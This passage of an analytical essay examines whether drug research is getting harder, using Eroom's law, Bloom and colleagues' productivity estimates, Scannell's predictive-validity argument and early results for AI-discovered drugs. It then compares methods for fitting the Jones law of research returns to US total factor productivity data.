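The data contain only approvals per year, total approvals and research effort, and all three are in this equation. Even a perfect dataset, with enough independent variation in N and I, would identify only λ, the ratio θ/c and the product βc, so it could not separate β from c. If one analyst assumes twice the c and θ that another does, and half the β, both predict the same number of approvals in every year, but the first analyst's r, which equals λ/β, is twice as high.

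Rounded figures for 1970–2007 show how wide the range is. With 25 approvals a year, research effort growing by 6% a year and λ = 1, approvals per researcher fall by 6% a year. Dividing that rate by 25 gives βc = 0.0024, so each new drug makes the next one about 0.24% harder to find, and difficulty doubles with every 289 drugs. These results hold whatever a drug is worth. The table shows what else follows from different assumptions about c.

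| Assumed gain per drug (c) | Growth of A per year | Rise in A over 37 years | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 1.1-fold | 24 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.5-fold | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.24% | 6% | 9.2-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 25% | 10,000-fold | 0.24 | 4.2 |

All four rows fit the approvals and the research effort equally well, even though drug research has almost no returns in the first row and returns close to those of chip research in the last. The approval record therefore cannot show whether r is above or below 1.

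Using the number of drugs as the level, A = N, would remove the free constant but require assuming that the hundredth drug is a 1% gain and the thousandth a 0.1% gain. A steady flow of approvals would then mean a falling growth rate, and research productivity would have declined even faster. Bloom and colleagues chose the flow of drugs to measure output partly because it is the more conservative option. In their summary of all the fields they studied, they leave the β column blank for every health technology because "units would matter" there.

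The assumption that c is the same for every drug is also doubtful. Bloom and colleagues note that only two or three of the new molecular entities approved in a typical year succeed commercially. If the average gain per drug changed over time, even the fall in research productivity would be uncertain. If c halved between 1970 and 2007, the 11-fold decline would become 22-fold, and if c doubled, the decline would be only about fivefold.

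### Years of life saved

Measuring health directly avoids treating all drugs as equal. Bloom and colleagues tried this for cancer as a whole, breast cancer and heart disease. They chose years of life as the unit because life expectancy tends to rise linearly rather than exponentially. In the United States it has grown by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. The highest national life expectancy for women has risen by 2.4 years per decade since 1840.

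Their measure starts from a simple model in which people face a constant risk δ₁ of dying from the disease in question and a constant risk δ₂ of dying from anything else. Life expectancy is then 1/(δ₁ + δ₂). Differentiating with respect to δ₁ shows that a small fall in the disease's death rate adds

[δ₁/(δ₁ + δ₂)] × life expectancy × proportional fall in δ₁

years of life. The term in square brackets is the share of deaths that the disease causes. If a disease causes a quarter of deaths and people can expect to live another 50 years, a 10% cut in its death rate adds about 0.25 × 50 × 0.1 = 1.25 years. The result carries over, with a usually small correction, to realistic cases where risks vary with age.

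The economists derived death rates for the two cancer series from the share of patients over 50 who survive five years after diagnosis. For heart disease, they used deaths per head among people aged 55 to 64, because much of the improvement came from people never developing the disease.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by counting articles in PubMed, a database of medical publications, because spending on individual diseases is hard to trace over decades. It counts either all articles indexed under a disease or only those reporting clinical trials. It then defines research productivity as years of life saved per article or per trial.

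| Disease and measure of effort | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.6% |
| All cancers, trials | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold | 5.1% |
| Breast cancer, publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 6.8% |
| Breast cancer, trials | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold | 10.1% |
| Heart disease, publications | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.7% |
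| Heart disease, trials | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold | 7.2% |

The cancer figures cover 1975 to 2006 and the heart disease figures cover 1968 to 2011. The paper gives slightly different yearly rates elsewhere for two of the cancer rows, but the rates above match the total declines.

Dividing the rise in effort by the fall in productivity gives the change in output. The number of years of life saved annually rose about threefold for all cancers, fell by more than a quarter for breast cancer and hardly changed for heart disease. The differences between the two rows for each disease come entirely from the measure of effort. Clinical trials multiplied much faster than publications, so research productivity for all cancers fell almost fivefold when effort is measured by trials, but hardly at all when it is measured by publications.

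Counts of publications and trials are both imperfect measures of research effort. Earlier studies often treated publications as an output of science rather than a measure of effort. If researchers now split the same work into more articles, the publication count exaggerates the growth of effort. The trial count gives a study of 50 patients the same weight as one of 5,000.

In both cancer series, research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then declined, a reversal that the averages don't show. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain from each cancer trial fell from more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people to just over 1. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than 1. The decline per trial for all cancers is therefore close to 10% a year when measured from 1985, twice the rate in the table, which is measured from 1975. Years of life saved through lower mortality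 from all cancers peaked around 1990, at more than 100 per 1,000 people, and had dropped to about 60 by the 2000s.

The Jones law with constant parameters cannot produce this hump, because when β is positive and λ is no greater than 1, research productivity falls whenever the technology improves and effort grows. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas become easier to find before they become harder to find. Delays could also create the hump, since a treatment tested in one decade may not reach most patients until the next.

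Earlier diagnosis is another possible explanation. If screening finds a tumour two years earlier, the patient lives two years longer after diagnosis even if the date of death does not change. The spread of mammography in the 1980s could therefore have raised five-year survival from breast cancer, and with it the measured years of life saved, by more than better treatment alone would have. These apparent gains would have stopped once screening stopped spreading. The heart disease series does not have this problem because it uses deaths in the whole age group.

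Years of life are a more meaningful unit than approvals, but they do not yield a single value of r either, because the result depends on how added years are converted into a percentage improvement in medicine. American life expectancy has grown by roughly 0.24% a year. If research effort grew by 5% a year, r would be about 0.05. Counting each additional year of life as a 10% improvement in medicine would instead put growth at 1.8% a year and r at 0.36.

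### The turn after 2010

In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues argued that the long decline in approvals per dollar had ended around 2010. Scannell describes the change since then as a modest uptick compared with the earlier fall. Approvals roughly doubled from their earlier level of 20 to 30 a year, but fewer patients were eligible for each new drug, partly because companies turned to rare diseases. If approvals double and each drug suits half as many people, the number of patients helped stays the same. In the notation above, n rose but c may have fallen.

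Scannell was more cautious in a more recent interview, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. When Lubroth asked what had changed since 2012, Scannell said that drugs per billion dollars had stopped falling and had "bumped around flat" since 2010.

*The endless frontier?* argues that R&D productivity has recently increased, after a period in the early 2000s when more drugs failed at every stage of development and trials took longer. Its evidence includes the growing number of drug approvals and the use of biological markers to match cancer treatments to patients.

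The series from Bloom and colleagues also shows a recovery but exaggerates it. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and only fivefold by 2014, which means it more than doubled in seven years. But 2007 was the low point of the series, and 2014 and 2015 were among the best years for approvals on record. The spending data again cover only the trade association's members, while the approvals cover all companies. If firms outside the association produced a growing share of new drugs, part of the apparent recovery comes from research spending that the series omits.

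There is good evidence that large companies' share of new drugs shrank. *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) followed the 16 leading drug companies from 2001 to 2020. Their share of FDA approvals fell from 76% in 2001 to 25% in 2020. Over the two decades they spent $1.54 trillion on R&D and launched 251 new drugs, which works out to more than $6 billion per drug. The paper concludes that productivity remains a "grand challenge" for the industry.

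Its spending totals and yearly approvals make it possible to check whether the trend turned within the 20 years. The last column of the table divides spending over the previous five years by the number of approvals in each period, as in the lag check for Eroom's law. All amounts are in current dollars.

| Period | R&D spending | New drugs | Spending per drug | Spending per drug, five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
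| 2001–2005 | $250 billion | 50 | $5.0 billion | n/a |
| 2006–2010 | $391 billion | 44 | $8.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2011–2015 | $424 billion | 89 | $4.8 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 2016–2020 | $477 billion | 68 | $7.0 billion | $6.2 billion |

The cost per drug nearly halved after 2010 and then rose again. With inflation of about 2% a year, the $7.0 billion of 2016–2020 equals about $5.2 billion in 2001–2005 prices, almost the same as the cost in that first period. This fits Scannell's description of a flat trend better than a recovery or a continued decline. Accounting for the lag matters here, unlike in the 60-year series, because it removes most of the spike in 2006–2010, when spending had jumped but the resulting drugs had not yet arrived.

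The 16 companies are an imperfect sample of the industry because Schuhmacher and colleagues selected them by their sales in 2020, which leaves out companies that had failed or shrunk by then. The companies discovered only 138 of the 251 drugs themselves. They licensed 56 and obtained 57 by buying other companies before approval, so some of the research spending on those drugs appears in other organizations' accounts.

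Much of the debate about a recovery is about which output to measure. Schuhmacher and colleagues define R&D productivity as the commercial value of new drugs relative to the money invested in them, and by this standard 7 of the 16 companies did not earn back their spending. In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell says that returns on drug research were high and stable from the 1960s to about 2000, while approvals per dollar collapsed. He says returns then declined and have probably been below the cost of capital in recent years, although the new obesity and diabetes drugs may have raised them slightly.

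FDA approvals of new drugs have stayed high since 2020. The Society of Chemical Industry's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* gives 50 for 2021, 37 for 2022, 55 for 2023 and 50 for 2024. Both it and the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025* give 46 for 2025, which makes the five-year average 48. In *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*, Hume (2026) reports another 46 approvals by mid-October 2026, half of them for drugs with a new mechanism of action. At that pace the year would end with about 58, one short of the record set in 2018.

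These counts exclude vaccines and cell and gene therapies, which a separate branch of the FDA approves, but companies' R&D budgets include them. As research shifts towards such treatments, approvals per dollar will understate what the spending produces. The annual list omits the COVID-19 vaccines, which Scannell uses as his example of an exceptionally valuable product.

Spending is harder to track to the present. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* puts worldwide R&D spending at $108 billion in 2006 and $141 billion in 2015. For 2025, the data company Clarivate forecast about $200 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, that gives about 0.23 approvals per billion dollars in 2025, compared with 0.19 to 0.28 in 2006 if approvals that year were in their usual range of 20 to 30.

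American consumer prices rose by about 60% over those 19 years, so approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by somewhere between a third and 100%. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources, one of them a forecast, but the likely error is much smaller than the contrast with Eroom's law. If the ratio had kept halving every nine years, it would have fallen to less than a quarter of its starting value.

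A single curve cannot fit the periods both before and after 2010. With λ = 1, the earlier data imply that each new drug made the next one about 0.24% harder to find. If approvals per unit of effort have been flat since then, the same equation implies that difficulty has stopped rising, and if they have risen, that difficulty has fallen. A λ below 1 makes the break sharper, because growing effort should then have reduced approvals per researcher even if difficulty had not risen. Either the pace constant θ increased after 2010, or an approval no longer represents the same amount of progress.

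## How much of the fall in drug research productivity is difficulty

The approval record shows that each new drug came to need far more research, but it does not show why. A simple fit of the Jones law sets λ to 1 and holds the pace constant θ fixed, so only the difficulty exponent β can account for the rising cost. Anything that makes new drugs more expensive therefore counts as difficulty, including causes that have little to do with how hard it is to find a molecule that helps patients.

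The equation for drug approvals shows how much this matters. If the number of approvals per year, n, stays flat, then

βcn = λg_I + g_θ,

where c is the gain per drug, g_I is the growth rate of research effort and g_θ is the growth rate of θ. The earlier estimate that each new drug makes the next one 0.24% harder to find assumed that λ is 1 and θ is constant. Suppose instead that stricter rules lower θ by 2% a year and that λ is 0.75. With effort growing by 6% a year, the right-hand side drops from 6% to 2.5%, and the estimate of difficulty to 0.10% per drug. Approvals and spending are identical in the two cases, so only outside evidence can decide between them.

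### The proposed causes

In their 2012 paper on Eroom's law, Scannell and three co-authors proposed four main causes of the decline. One is the "better than the Beatles" problem, named for the idea that new pop songs would sell badly if each had to improve on the Beatles and the old records were free. Old drugs are nearly free too. Scannell notes that generics often settle at around 10% of the branded price, and that their share of American prescriptions rose from about a third in 1994 to more than 90%.

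A new drug must improve on the good, cheap ones already available, and small improvements are expensive to prove. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it has to detect, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many patients. Larger trials make a new drug more expensive to develop even though a molecule with a given effect is no harder to find than before, so the added cost is not scientific difficulty. But because this cost grows with the stock of past successes, as difficulty does in the Jones law, a fitted β includes it.

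The second proposed cause is stricter regulation. *Managing risks in drug discovery* cites 2008 FDA guidance that required a long-term heart-safety trial for every new diabetes drug. Such a rule raises the cost of testing a drug rather than of finding one, so it belongs in θ. Changes in ethics had a similar effect. Scannell points out that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that may have been very productive but would horrify people today.

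The third explanation is over-spending. High returns led companies to hire more researchers and race each other to the same targets. If ten companies pursue one target, spending rises tenfold while useful output hardly changes. A λ below 1 describes this duplication. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but research spending now exceeds profits. Cancer research is especially crowded, with around 1,500 compounds in human trials as of 2018.

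The fourth is too much faith in brute force. Starting in the 1980s and 1990s, companies increasingly replaced tests on live animals and cells with automated screening of huge chemical libraries against single proteins. If the new method finds fewer good drugs, productivity falls because of a choice companies could reverse, which again lowers θ.

One explanation is that researchers have used up the easy targets, or "low-hanging fruit". It fits the idea of rising scientific difficulty most directly, but Scannell ranks it low. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, give four reasons. People who use the explanation rarely define "low-hanging fruit". They may underestimate how hard the early discoveries were. A successful drug makes the next one less valuable, but not harder to discover. And the argument may be circular, because falling productivity is often the only evidence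 that the remaining targets are harder. Scannell adds that the number of possible compounds is practically unlimited and that many drug targets remain unexploited.

The charge of circularity is strong, and it applies equally to a β estimated from productivity data alone. The point about supply is weaker, because the many untried targets may not be as good as the ones already used.

### Evidence from drug laws and project records

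Two American laws provide a rough test of the regulatory explanation. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs work, and in 1992 it let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. On Scannell's 2012 graph, approvals per billion dollars dip after the 1962 law and rise in the mid-1990s, when the FDA cleared a backlog of applications and several HIV drugs arrived.

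Swings this quick are hard to attribute to science, so regulation clearly affects the ratio. But a single law should cause a one-time change, not a steady decline, and clearing a backlog only moves approvals from one year to another. The long decline continued at about the same pace before and after these events. Regulation could explain that trend only if it had become steadily more demanding for six decades.

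Records of individual projects provide a more direct test. *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni, 2011) followed more than 28,000 compounds from 1990 onwards and linked the decline to research becoming more concentrated in areas with a high risk of failure. *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?* (Riccaboni, 2012) gives the figures, some of which appear below. The success rate is the share of projects that reached the market, and sales are yearly averages for a branded drug.

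| Area | Success rate | Average sales | Share of projects, 1990–1999 | Share of projects, 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.3% | $92 million | 16.6% | 23.4% |
| Nervous system | 2.9% | $44 million | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Heart and circulation | 4.9% | $46 million | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| Urinary, reproductive and sex hormones | 11.8% | $21 million | 4.0% | 2.9% |

Companies moved from heart disease, where about one project in 20 succeeded, to cancer, where about one in 80 did. This made the average project harder, even though no disease had become harder. Multiplying sales by the success rate gives about $2.2 million a year per heart project and $1.2 million per cancer project, so higher sales do not explain the move. A likely reason is that effective generics already treated high blood pressure and high cholesterol, so companies could not expect a new heart drug to sell as well as the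 old ones had. If so, competition from existing drugs pushed research into harder diseases.

Riccaboni estimates that projects begun in 2000–2004 will produce 48% as many new drugs per year as those begun in the 1990s, and attributes the fall to the changed mix of projects. But changes in the shares of projects across the 11 broad areas in his table explain only a small part of the fall. If each area keeps its own success rate, these changes lower the average success rate from 4.5% to 4.2%, a drop of about 7%. The rest must come from moves towards harder diseases within each area, lower success against the same diseases, or a change in the number of projects.

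Later data also weaken the case that the mix is the main cause. *The endless frontier?*, which extends the same research to 2017, finds that companies kept moving into cancer and other risky areas after 2010, yet failure rates fell at every stage. The drop in Phase III, the large final trials, was not statistically significant, and failure rates in clinical trials remained above their 1990s level. Drugs for the nervous system did worse in Phase III than before, and only one of 86 Alzheimer's projects over ten years won approval. Difficulty therefore differs greatly between diseases and can rise or fall over time.

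### How well laboratory models predict results in patients

Scannell's later work offers an explanation for both the long decline and the partial recovery. Before a drug reaches patients, researchers judge it using laboratory tests, animal experiments and computer models. The predictive validity of each method is the correlation between candidate drugs' scores and their usefulness in people. A validity of 1 means the method ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it gives no information.

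Scannell and Bosley model drug research as a search for rare good candidates, with test scores and usefulness both following a bell curve. In an invented example, one compound in 1,000 is good enough for patients, meaning its usefulness is at least 3.09 standard deviations above average. A company tests 10,000 compounds and picks the one with the highest score, which is typically about 3.72 standard deviations above the average score.

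If the test's validity is 0.6, the compound's expected usefulness is 0.6 × 3.72 = 2.23, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The compound is good enough if its actual usefulness exceeds the expected value by at least 0.86, a little over one standard deviation, which happens about 14% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for a validity of 0.4.

| Compounds tested | Validity | Top score | Expected usefulness | Chance that the top compound is good |
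|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 3.72 | 2.23 | 14.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.72 | 1.49 | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 4.75 | 1.90 | 9.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.4 | 5.20 | 2.08 | 13.5% |

Testing a thousand times as many compounds does not quite make up for the drop in validity from 0.6 to 0.4. Very high scores are rare, so each tenfold increase in compounds raises the top score by only about half a standard deviation. Low validity reduces that gain further, because a larger search with a poor test mostly finds compounds that happen to score well on it.

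Scannell, Bosley and colleagues report similar results from the full model in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. With 10,000 candidates, increasing validity from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the chance of choosing a good one from 5% to 10%, about as much as testing 40 times as many candidates would. Many biologists would consider a 0.1 difference in correlation too small to notice.

Antibiotics are their main historical example. In the early 1930s the German scientist Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes on infected mice, which led to Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind. One of the early dyes protected mice but did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body had to convert it into its active form. Decades later, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 automated screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against single bacterial proteins. It found five promising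 leads but no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. Many of the compounds that blocked an isolated protein could not get into a living bacterium or stay there.

The comparison is not entirely fair, since the later companies had the harder goal of finding drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria. Scannell and colleagues reply that the industry found many such drugs between the 1940s and 1960s with methods similar to Domagk's.

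Animal tests of stroke treatments show the same weakness. By 2007 at least 883 candidate treatments had shown some benefit in animals, and researchers had tried 97 of them in patients, but only two clearly worked. In the animal studies of tirilazad, one of the failures, the median delay between the stroke and treatment was 10 minutes, compared with five hours in the human trials.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the validity of models declined across the industry because good models fall out of use. An accurate model of stomach acid, for example, leads to effective ulcer drugs, which become cheap generics and end most research on ulcers. Poor models of cancer or Alzheimer's disease lead to few good drugs, so the diseases remain poorly treated and researchers keep using the models.

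This hypothesis partly restores the "low-hanging fruit" explanation that Scannell had ranked low, because Scannell and Bosley describe predictive models as an important kind of fruit. If past successes use up the diseases with good models, research gets harder as medicine advances, as a positive β implies. If companies instead gave up good tests for faster ones, as they may have done with antibiotics, the loss belongs in θ and companies could reverse it.

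New models can also make research easier. Drug companies could hardly work on hepatitis C until scientists got the virus's genetic material to copy itself reliably in cultured cells, about a decade after isolating the virus. Drugs that cure the disease followed. Scannell attributes part of the rise in approvals since 2010 to genetic methods, which allow better models of rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. In the Jones law, such changes would raise θ.

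The hypothesis is hard to test because almost nobody can measure validity directly. Companies try only a tiny fraction of candidates in people, and never those that the laboratory tests rejected. Even telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of candidates. The arithmetic shows that a modest decline in validity could offset enormous technical gains, but no historical series shows how large the decline was. We can't calculate from this evidence what percentage of Eroom's law is due to scientific difficulty. The evidence does suggest that the share is well under 100%, and that a good part of the rest is indirect, with cheap generics driving research towards diseases that were always hard.

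### Cheaper tools and more expensive drugs

Drug research tools improved enormously while productivity fell. According to Drug Target Review, DNA sequencing became ten billion times more efficient, and X-ray crystallography, which reveals the shapes of proteins, became ten thousand times more efficient. Scannell and Bosley report that combinatorial chemistry let each chemist make about 800 times as many compounds per year.

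These gains had little effect on the cost of a drug because they came at stages that were not the main constraint. Let D be the cost of discovering one candidate, T the average cost of testing it in people, and p the chance that it wins approval. The cost per approved drug is then

(D + T)/p.

Suppose D is $20 million, T is $80 million and p is 10%, roughly the share of drugs entering human trials that succeed. Each approved drug then costs $1 billion. If discovery became free, the cost would fall only to $800 million. If the free method also produced slightly worse candidates, so that p dropped to 8%, the cost would be back at $1 billion, and at 5% it would be $1.6 billion. Doubling p, with no savings on discovery, would halve the cost to $500 million.

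Failures matter so much because companies pay for them too. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75% of development costs to them. The bottleneck is therefore choosing what to test in people, and the tests themselves.

A fitted progress curve thus depends heavily on which stage's output is measured. A curve for sequencing would show very high returns to research, while a curve for approvals over the same decades shows a steep decline in productivity. Forecasters face a similar problem with AI research, where experiments may limit progress even if ideas become easy to produce.

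### What AI has changed so far

AI has shortened the work before trials. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose targets and design molecules, reports taking 12 to 18 months to go from the start of a project to a candidate ready for preclinical safety studies, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. This saves one to three years of the 10 to 15 that a new drug normally takes.

The evidence from trials is thinner. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), an early count by Jayatunga and colleagues, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, and 4 of 10 in Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work. The usual rates are about 70% and 33%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

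If AI made no difference, a Phase I result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time, and a Phase II result at least this good about 43% of the time. So there is some evidence that AI produces safer molecules, but none yet that it is better at choosing which biological mechanism to target. Scannell's account would predict this pattern, since AI has helped most with chemistry, while drug research is short of good models of disease.

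No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that the FDA should rule on in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. A clearer case is Insilico's rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients.

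Sceptics doubt that faster discovery will raise productivity at all. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase II to a slow toll booth that delays a fast car as long as a slow one. He also reports that Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in the technology, expects an abundance of AI-generated candidates to worsen the industry's productivity in the near term. If AI doubles the number of candidates and p stays the same, approvals and trial costs both double, so the cost per drug hardly changes. That cost rises if the additional candidates are worse or are concentrated in the same diseases.

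In his chapter for the OECD, Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term because it needs good training data, which laboratory models that fail to identify good drugs cannot supply. The chapter predates the current generation of AI systems, but better reasoning alone does not provide the missing measurements from patients.

The same arithmetic supports the hopeful view. If AI made predictions about patients even slightly more accurate, the gain could exceed that from decades of faster screening. *AI's next pharma challenge* (Davis Plüss, 2026) reports that companies are also betting on AI to fix the bottleneck of slow, expensive human trials, which would lower T.

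The trial results so far cannot settle the question, because the drugs now in late trials came from AI tools that are several years old. At the usual pace of development, most approvals of drugs that companies start designing with 2026 AI systems would come no earlier than the second half of the 2030s.

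## Four ways to fit the curve, tried on US productivity

Two growth rates were enough to estimate r for chips, but r could not be determined from the drug record. The US economy allows a fuller test because yearly data on both research effort and total factor productivity (TFP) go back to 1948. Erdil and colleagues survey four ways of fitting the Jones law and try two of them, the growth-ratio method and maximum likelihood, on these data.

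The law has three constants, θ, β and λ. Fitting them requires growth rates for at least three periods, and therefore at least four readings of A. Allowing for random variation adds at least one more constant, which requires at least one more period. An analyst with fewer readings has to assume the value of at least one constant.

### Dividing the growth rates

The growth-ratio method, r = g_A/g_I, needs only two average growth rates and is exact in balanced growth. Erdil and colleagues show that it also works whenever effort keeps rising and λ is large, because the latest and highest effort dominates the λ-weighted total. When λ is small, early effort counts almost as much as late effort, and the estimate can be very inaccurate.

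An invented example shows how large the error can be. Let β and λ both equal 1, so the true r is 1, and let effort grow by 2% a year. The balanced pace of progress is then also 2% a year, but the field is young and starts at 10%. After 20 years, A has risen about 3.5-fold, an average of 6.2% a year, and the method gives an r of 3.1. After a century it still gives 1.7. Both estimates are too high because they include early gains that came from easy problems rather than from growth in effort.

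An analyst who knows λ from elsewhere can do better with three readings of A, at times 0, 1 and 2. The solution of the Jones law implies that

[A₂^β − A₀^β] / [A₁^β − A₀^β] = (λ-weighted effort from 0 to 2) / (λ-weighted effort from 0 to 1),

and β is the only unknown. In the invented field, readings at the start, after 10 years and after 20 years are 1, 2.11 and 3.46. Effort over the full period is 2.22 times effort over the first half, and β = 1 solves the equation.

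### Regression on logarithms

With many readings, an analyst can estimate β and λ together. Taking logarithms of the Jones law gives

ln g_A ≈ ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I + error,

where g_A is the average growth rate over a short interval, A is the level at its start and I is average effort during it. This is a straight-line relationship, so ordinary least squares can find the values of ln θ, β and λ that leave the smallest squared errors. The method does not depend on knowing the exact distribution of the errors, and Erdil and colleagues prefer it when there is serious doubt about the right model.

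Its main weakness is the logarithm on the left. Only positive numbers have logarithms, so output must rise in every interval. American TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, which rules the method out for yearly data. A single year of near-zero growth can also dominate the fit, because on a logarithmic scale 0.02% growth is as far below 2% as 200% is above it.

Dropping the bad years would discard the periods in which research appeared to yield least. Using longer intervals would let output rise in every one, but the law depends on the average of I^λ, which differs from (average of I)^λ if effort changes much within the interval. The regression therefore needs intervals long enough for A to rise and short enough for I to stay nearly constant, and some records have none.

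### Maximum likelihood with random noise

A third approach builds randomness into the law itself, so that output can fall by bad luck. One version that Erdil and colleagues discuss is

dA/A = θA^(−β)I^λ dt + σA^(−β/2)I^(λ/2) dW.

The first term on the right is the ordinary Jones law. In the second, dW is a random step drawn from a bell curve with variance dt, and σ (sigma) sets the amount of noise. The powers in the noise term are half those in the first term because the spread of a sum of independent random steps grows with the square root of their number. Quadrupling I^λ quadruples expected progress but only doubles the spread around it.

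For any choice of θ, β, λ and σ, the equation gives a probability density for each year's output, given the year before. Suppose one choice predicts growth of 1.5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and growth turns out to be 3.5%. The density at 3.5% is then 61% of its peak. For a second choice that predicts 3% with the same standard deviation, it is 97% of the peak. Multiplying the densities for all the years gives the likelihood of the whole record, and the method selects the constants that make it largest.

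A bell curve fits sudden jumps poorly. Under the second choice, growth of 23% in one year would lie ten standard deviations from the prediction, which is practically impossible under a bell curve. The fitting procedure would distort σ, β and λ for the entire record to make that year less improbable. Software often improves in such jumps, as the chess engine Stockfish did in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

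Erdil and colleagues therefore also use stable distributions. These include the bell curve, but most of them have "heavy tails", meaning extreme values are much more common. The sum of independent draws from a stable distribution follows a distribution of the same shape, so the model is consistent whether its time steps are days or years. With a stability parameter of 1.5, which gives heavy tails, doubling the size of a large jump makes it only about 2.8 times rarer. One breakthrough then has much less influence on the estimates of β and λ.

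Maximum likelihood makes the best use of abundant data, but it can give wrong estimates if the noise is assumed to have the wrong form. For example, researchers working at the same time may have independent luck, which averages out in a large workforce. Or they may share their luck, as when a new instrument helps everyone at once, and then a larger workforce doesn't average it out. Both assumptions are reasonable and their equations look almost the same, but Erdil and colleagues found that the choice between them substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

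### Bayesian updating with wide priors

When a record consists of little more than a starting level and a final level, many sets of constants fit it perfectly and maximum likelihood has no single answer. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what values the constants might have before the analyst sees the data. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the likelihood:

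P(constants | data) ∝ P(data | constants) × P(constants).

Erdil and colleagues give β and λ each a wide prior, the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, with a median of 1 and 90% of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7. The implied prior for r also has a median of 1, with a 90% range of 0.027 to 37.5, so it builds in almost no assumption about whether returns are high or low.

Even one observation narrows this range a great deal. If effort rose tenfold while A rose a hundredfold, an r of 0.03 would require an extraordinary value of θ or extraordinary luck, so it gets little weight under Bayes' rule. The method also shows how uncertain the estimate is, which the growth ratio does not.

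But the Jones law can't be tested with only one observation, and the reported range assumes that it holds. The prior for θ also affects the result more than its width suggests. To set it, the analyst has to decide what pace of progress would be normal, and Erdil and colleagues found that slower progress than this tends to count as evidence of a low r. They warn against choosing a narrow prior based on a hunch about the same data, since the analyst would then count the evidence twice.

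### Why smooth growth hides the two exponents

More data do not always help. Suppose that output and effort both grow at constant rates, a for output and b for effort. Then ln I rises by b/a for every unit rise in ln A, so apart from a constant

−β ln A + λ ln I = (λb/a − β) ln A.

The record depends only on the difference in brackets, which must be zero for growth to stay constant. A λ of 1 with a β of b/a and a λ of 2 with a β of 2b/a fit equally well, so the record determines the ratio r = a/b but not λ and β separately.

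Statisticians call this problem collinearity. To separate two causes, a researcher must observe one changing without the other. The effects of each would be visible if effort had doubled while the technology stood still, or if the technology had advanced while effort stayed flat. When both always rise together, extra effort might be speeding up progress a lot while difficulty rises steeply, or only a little while difficulty rises slowly.

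Real series are never perfectly smooth, so the severity of the problem depends on the correlation between ln A and ln I. If that correlation is ρ (rho), the effective sample for estimating β and λ separately is the actual sample multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the sample, 0.9 leaves 19% and 0.99 leaves 2%. The estimate of r does not lose precision in the same way, provided λ is clearly above zero.

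That condition matters because λ = 0 and β = 0 also fit a smooth record perfectly. With those values, effort has no effect, difficulty does not rise, and the technology improves at a constant rate for reasons the model leaves out.

### The American record, 1948–2014

Bloom and colleagues measure American research effort by applying their usual wage adjustment to national investment in "intellectual property products", which are mostly research and development but also include software, music, books and films. On this measure, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. Most of the drop comes from a 23-fold rise in effort, while slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

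Between 1948 and 2014, TFP grew by an average of 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, so TFP rose by about 21% with each doubling of research effort. Bloom and colleagues instead estimated β by comparing the fall in research productivity between early and late decades with the rise in TFP. Their published study gives a β of about 3.1, slightly below the 3.4 in their working paper. Erdil and colleagues generally advise against this method because it can be inaccurate, but they put its error here at a few percent.

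They fitted the law with bell-curve noise by maximum likelihood. The table compares the results, with standard errors in brackets where they exist.

| Method | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth ratio | assumed to be 1 | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Bloom and colleagues | assumed to be 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.33 (0.82) | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.245 |
| Maximum likelihood, refits with λ above 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.251 (0.056) |

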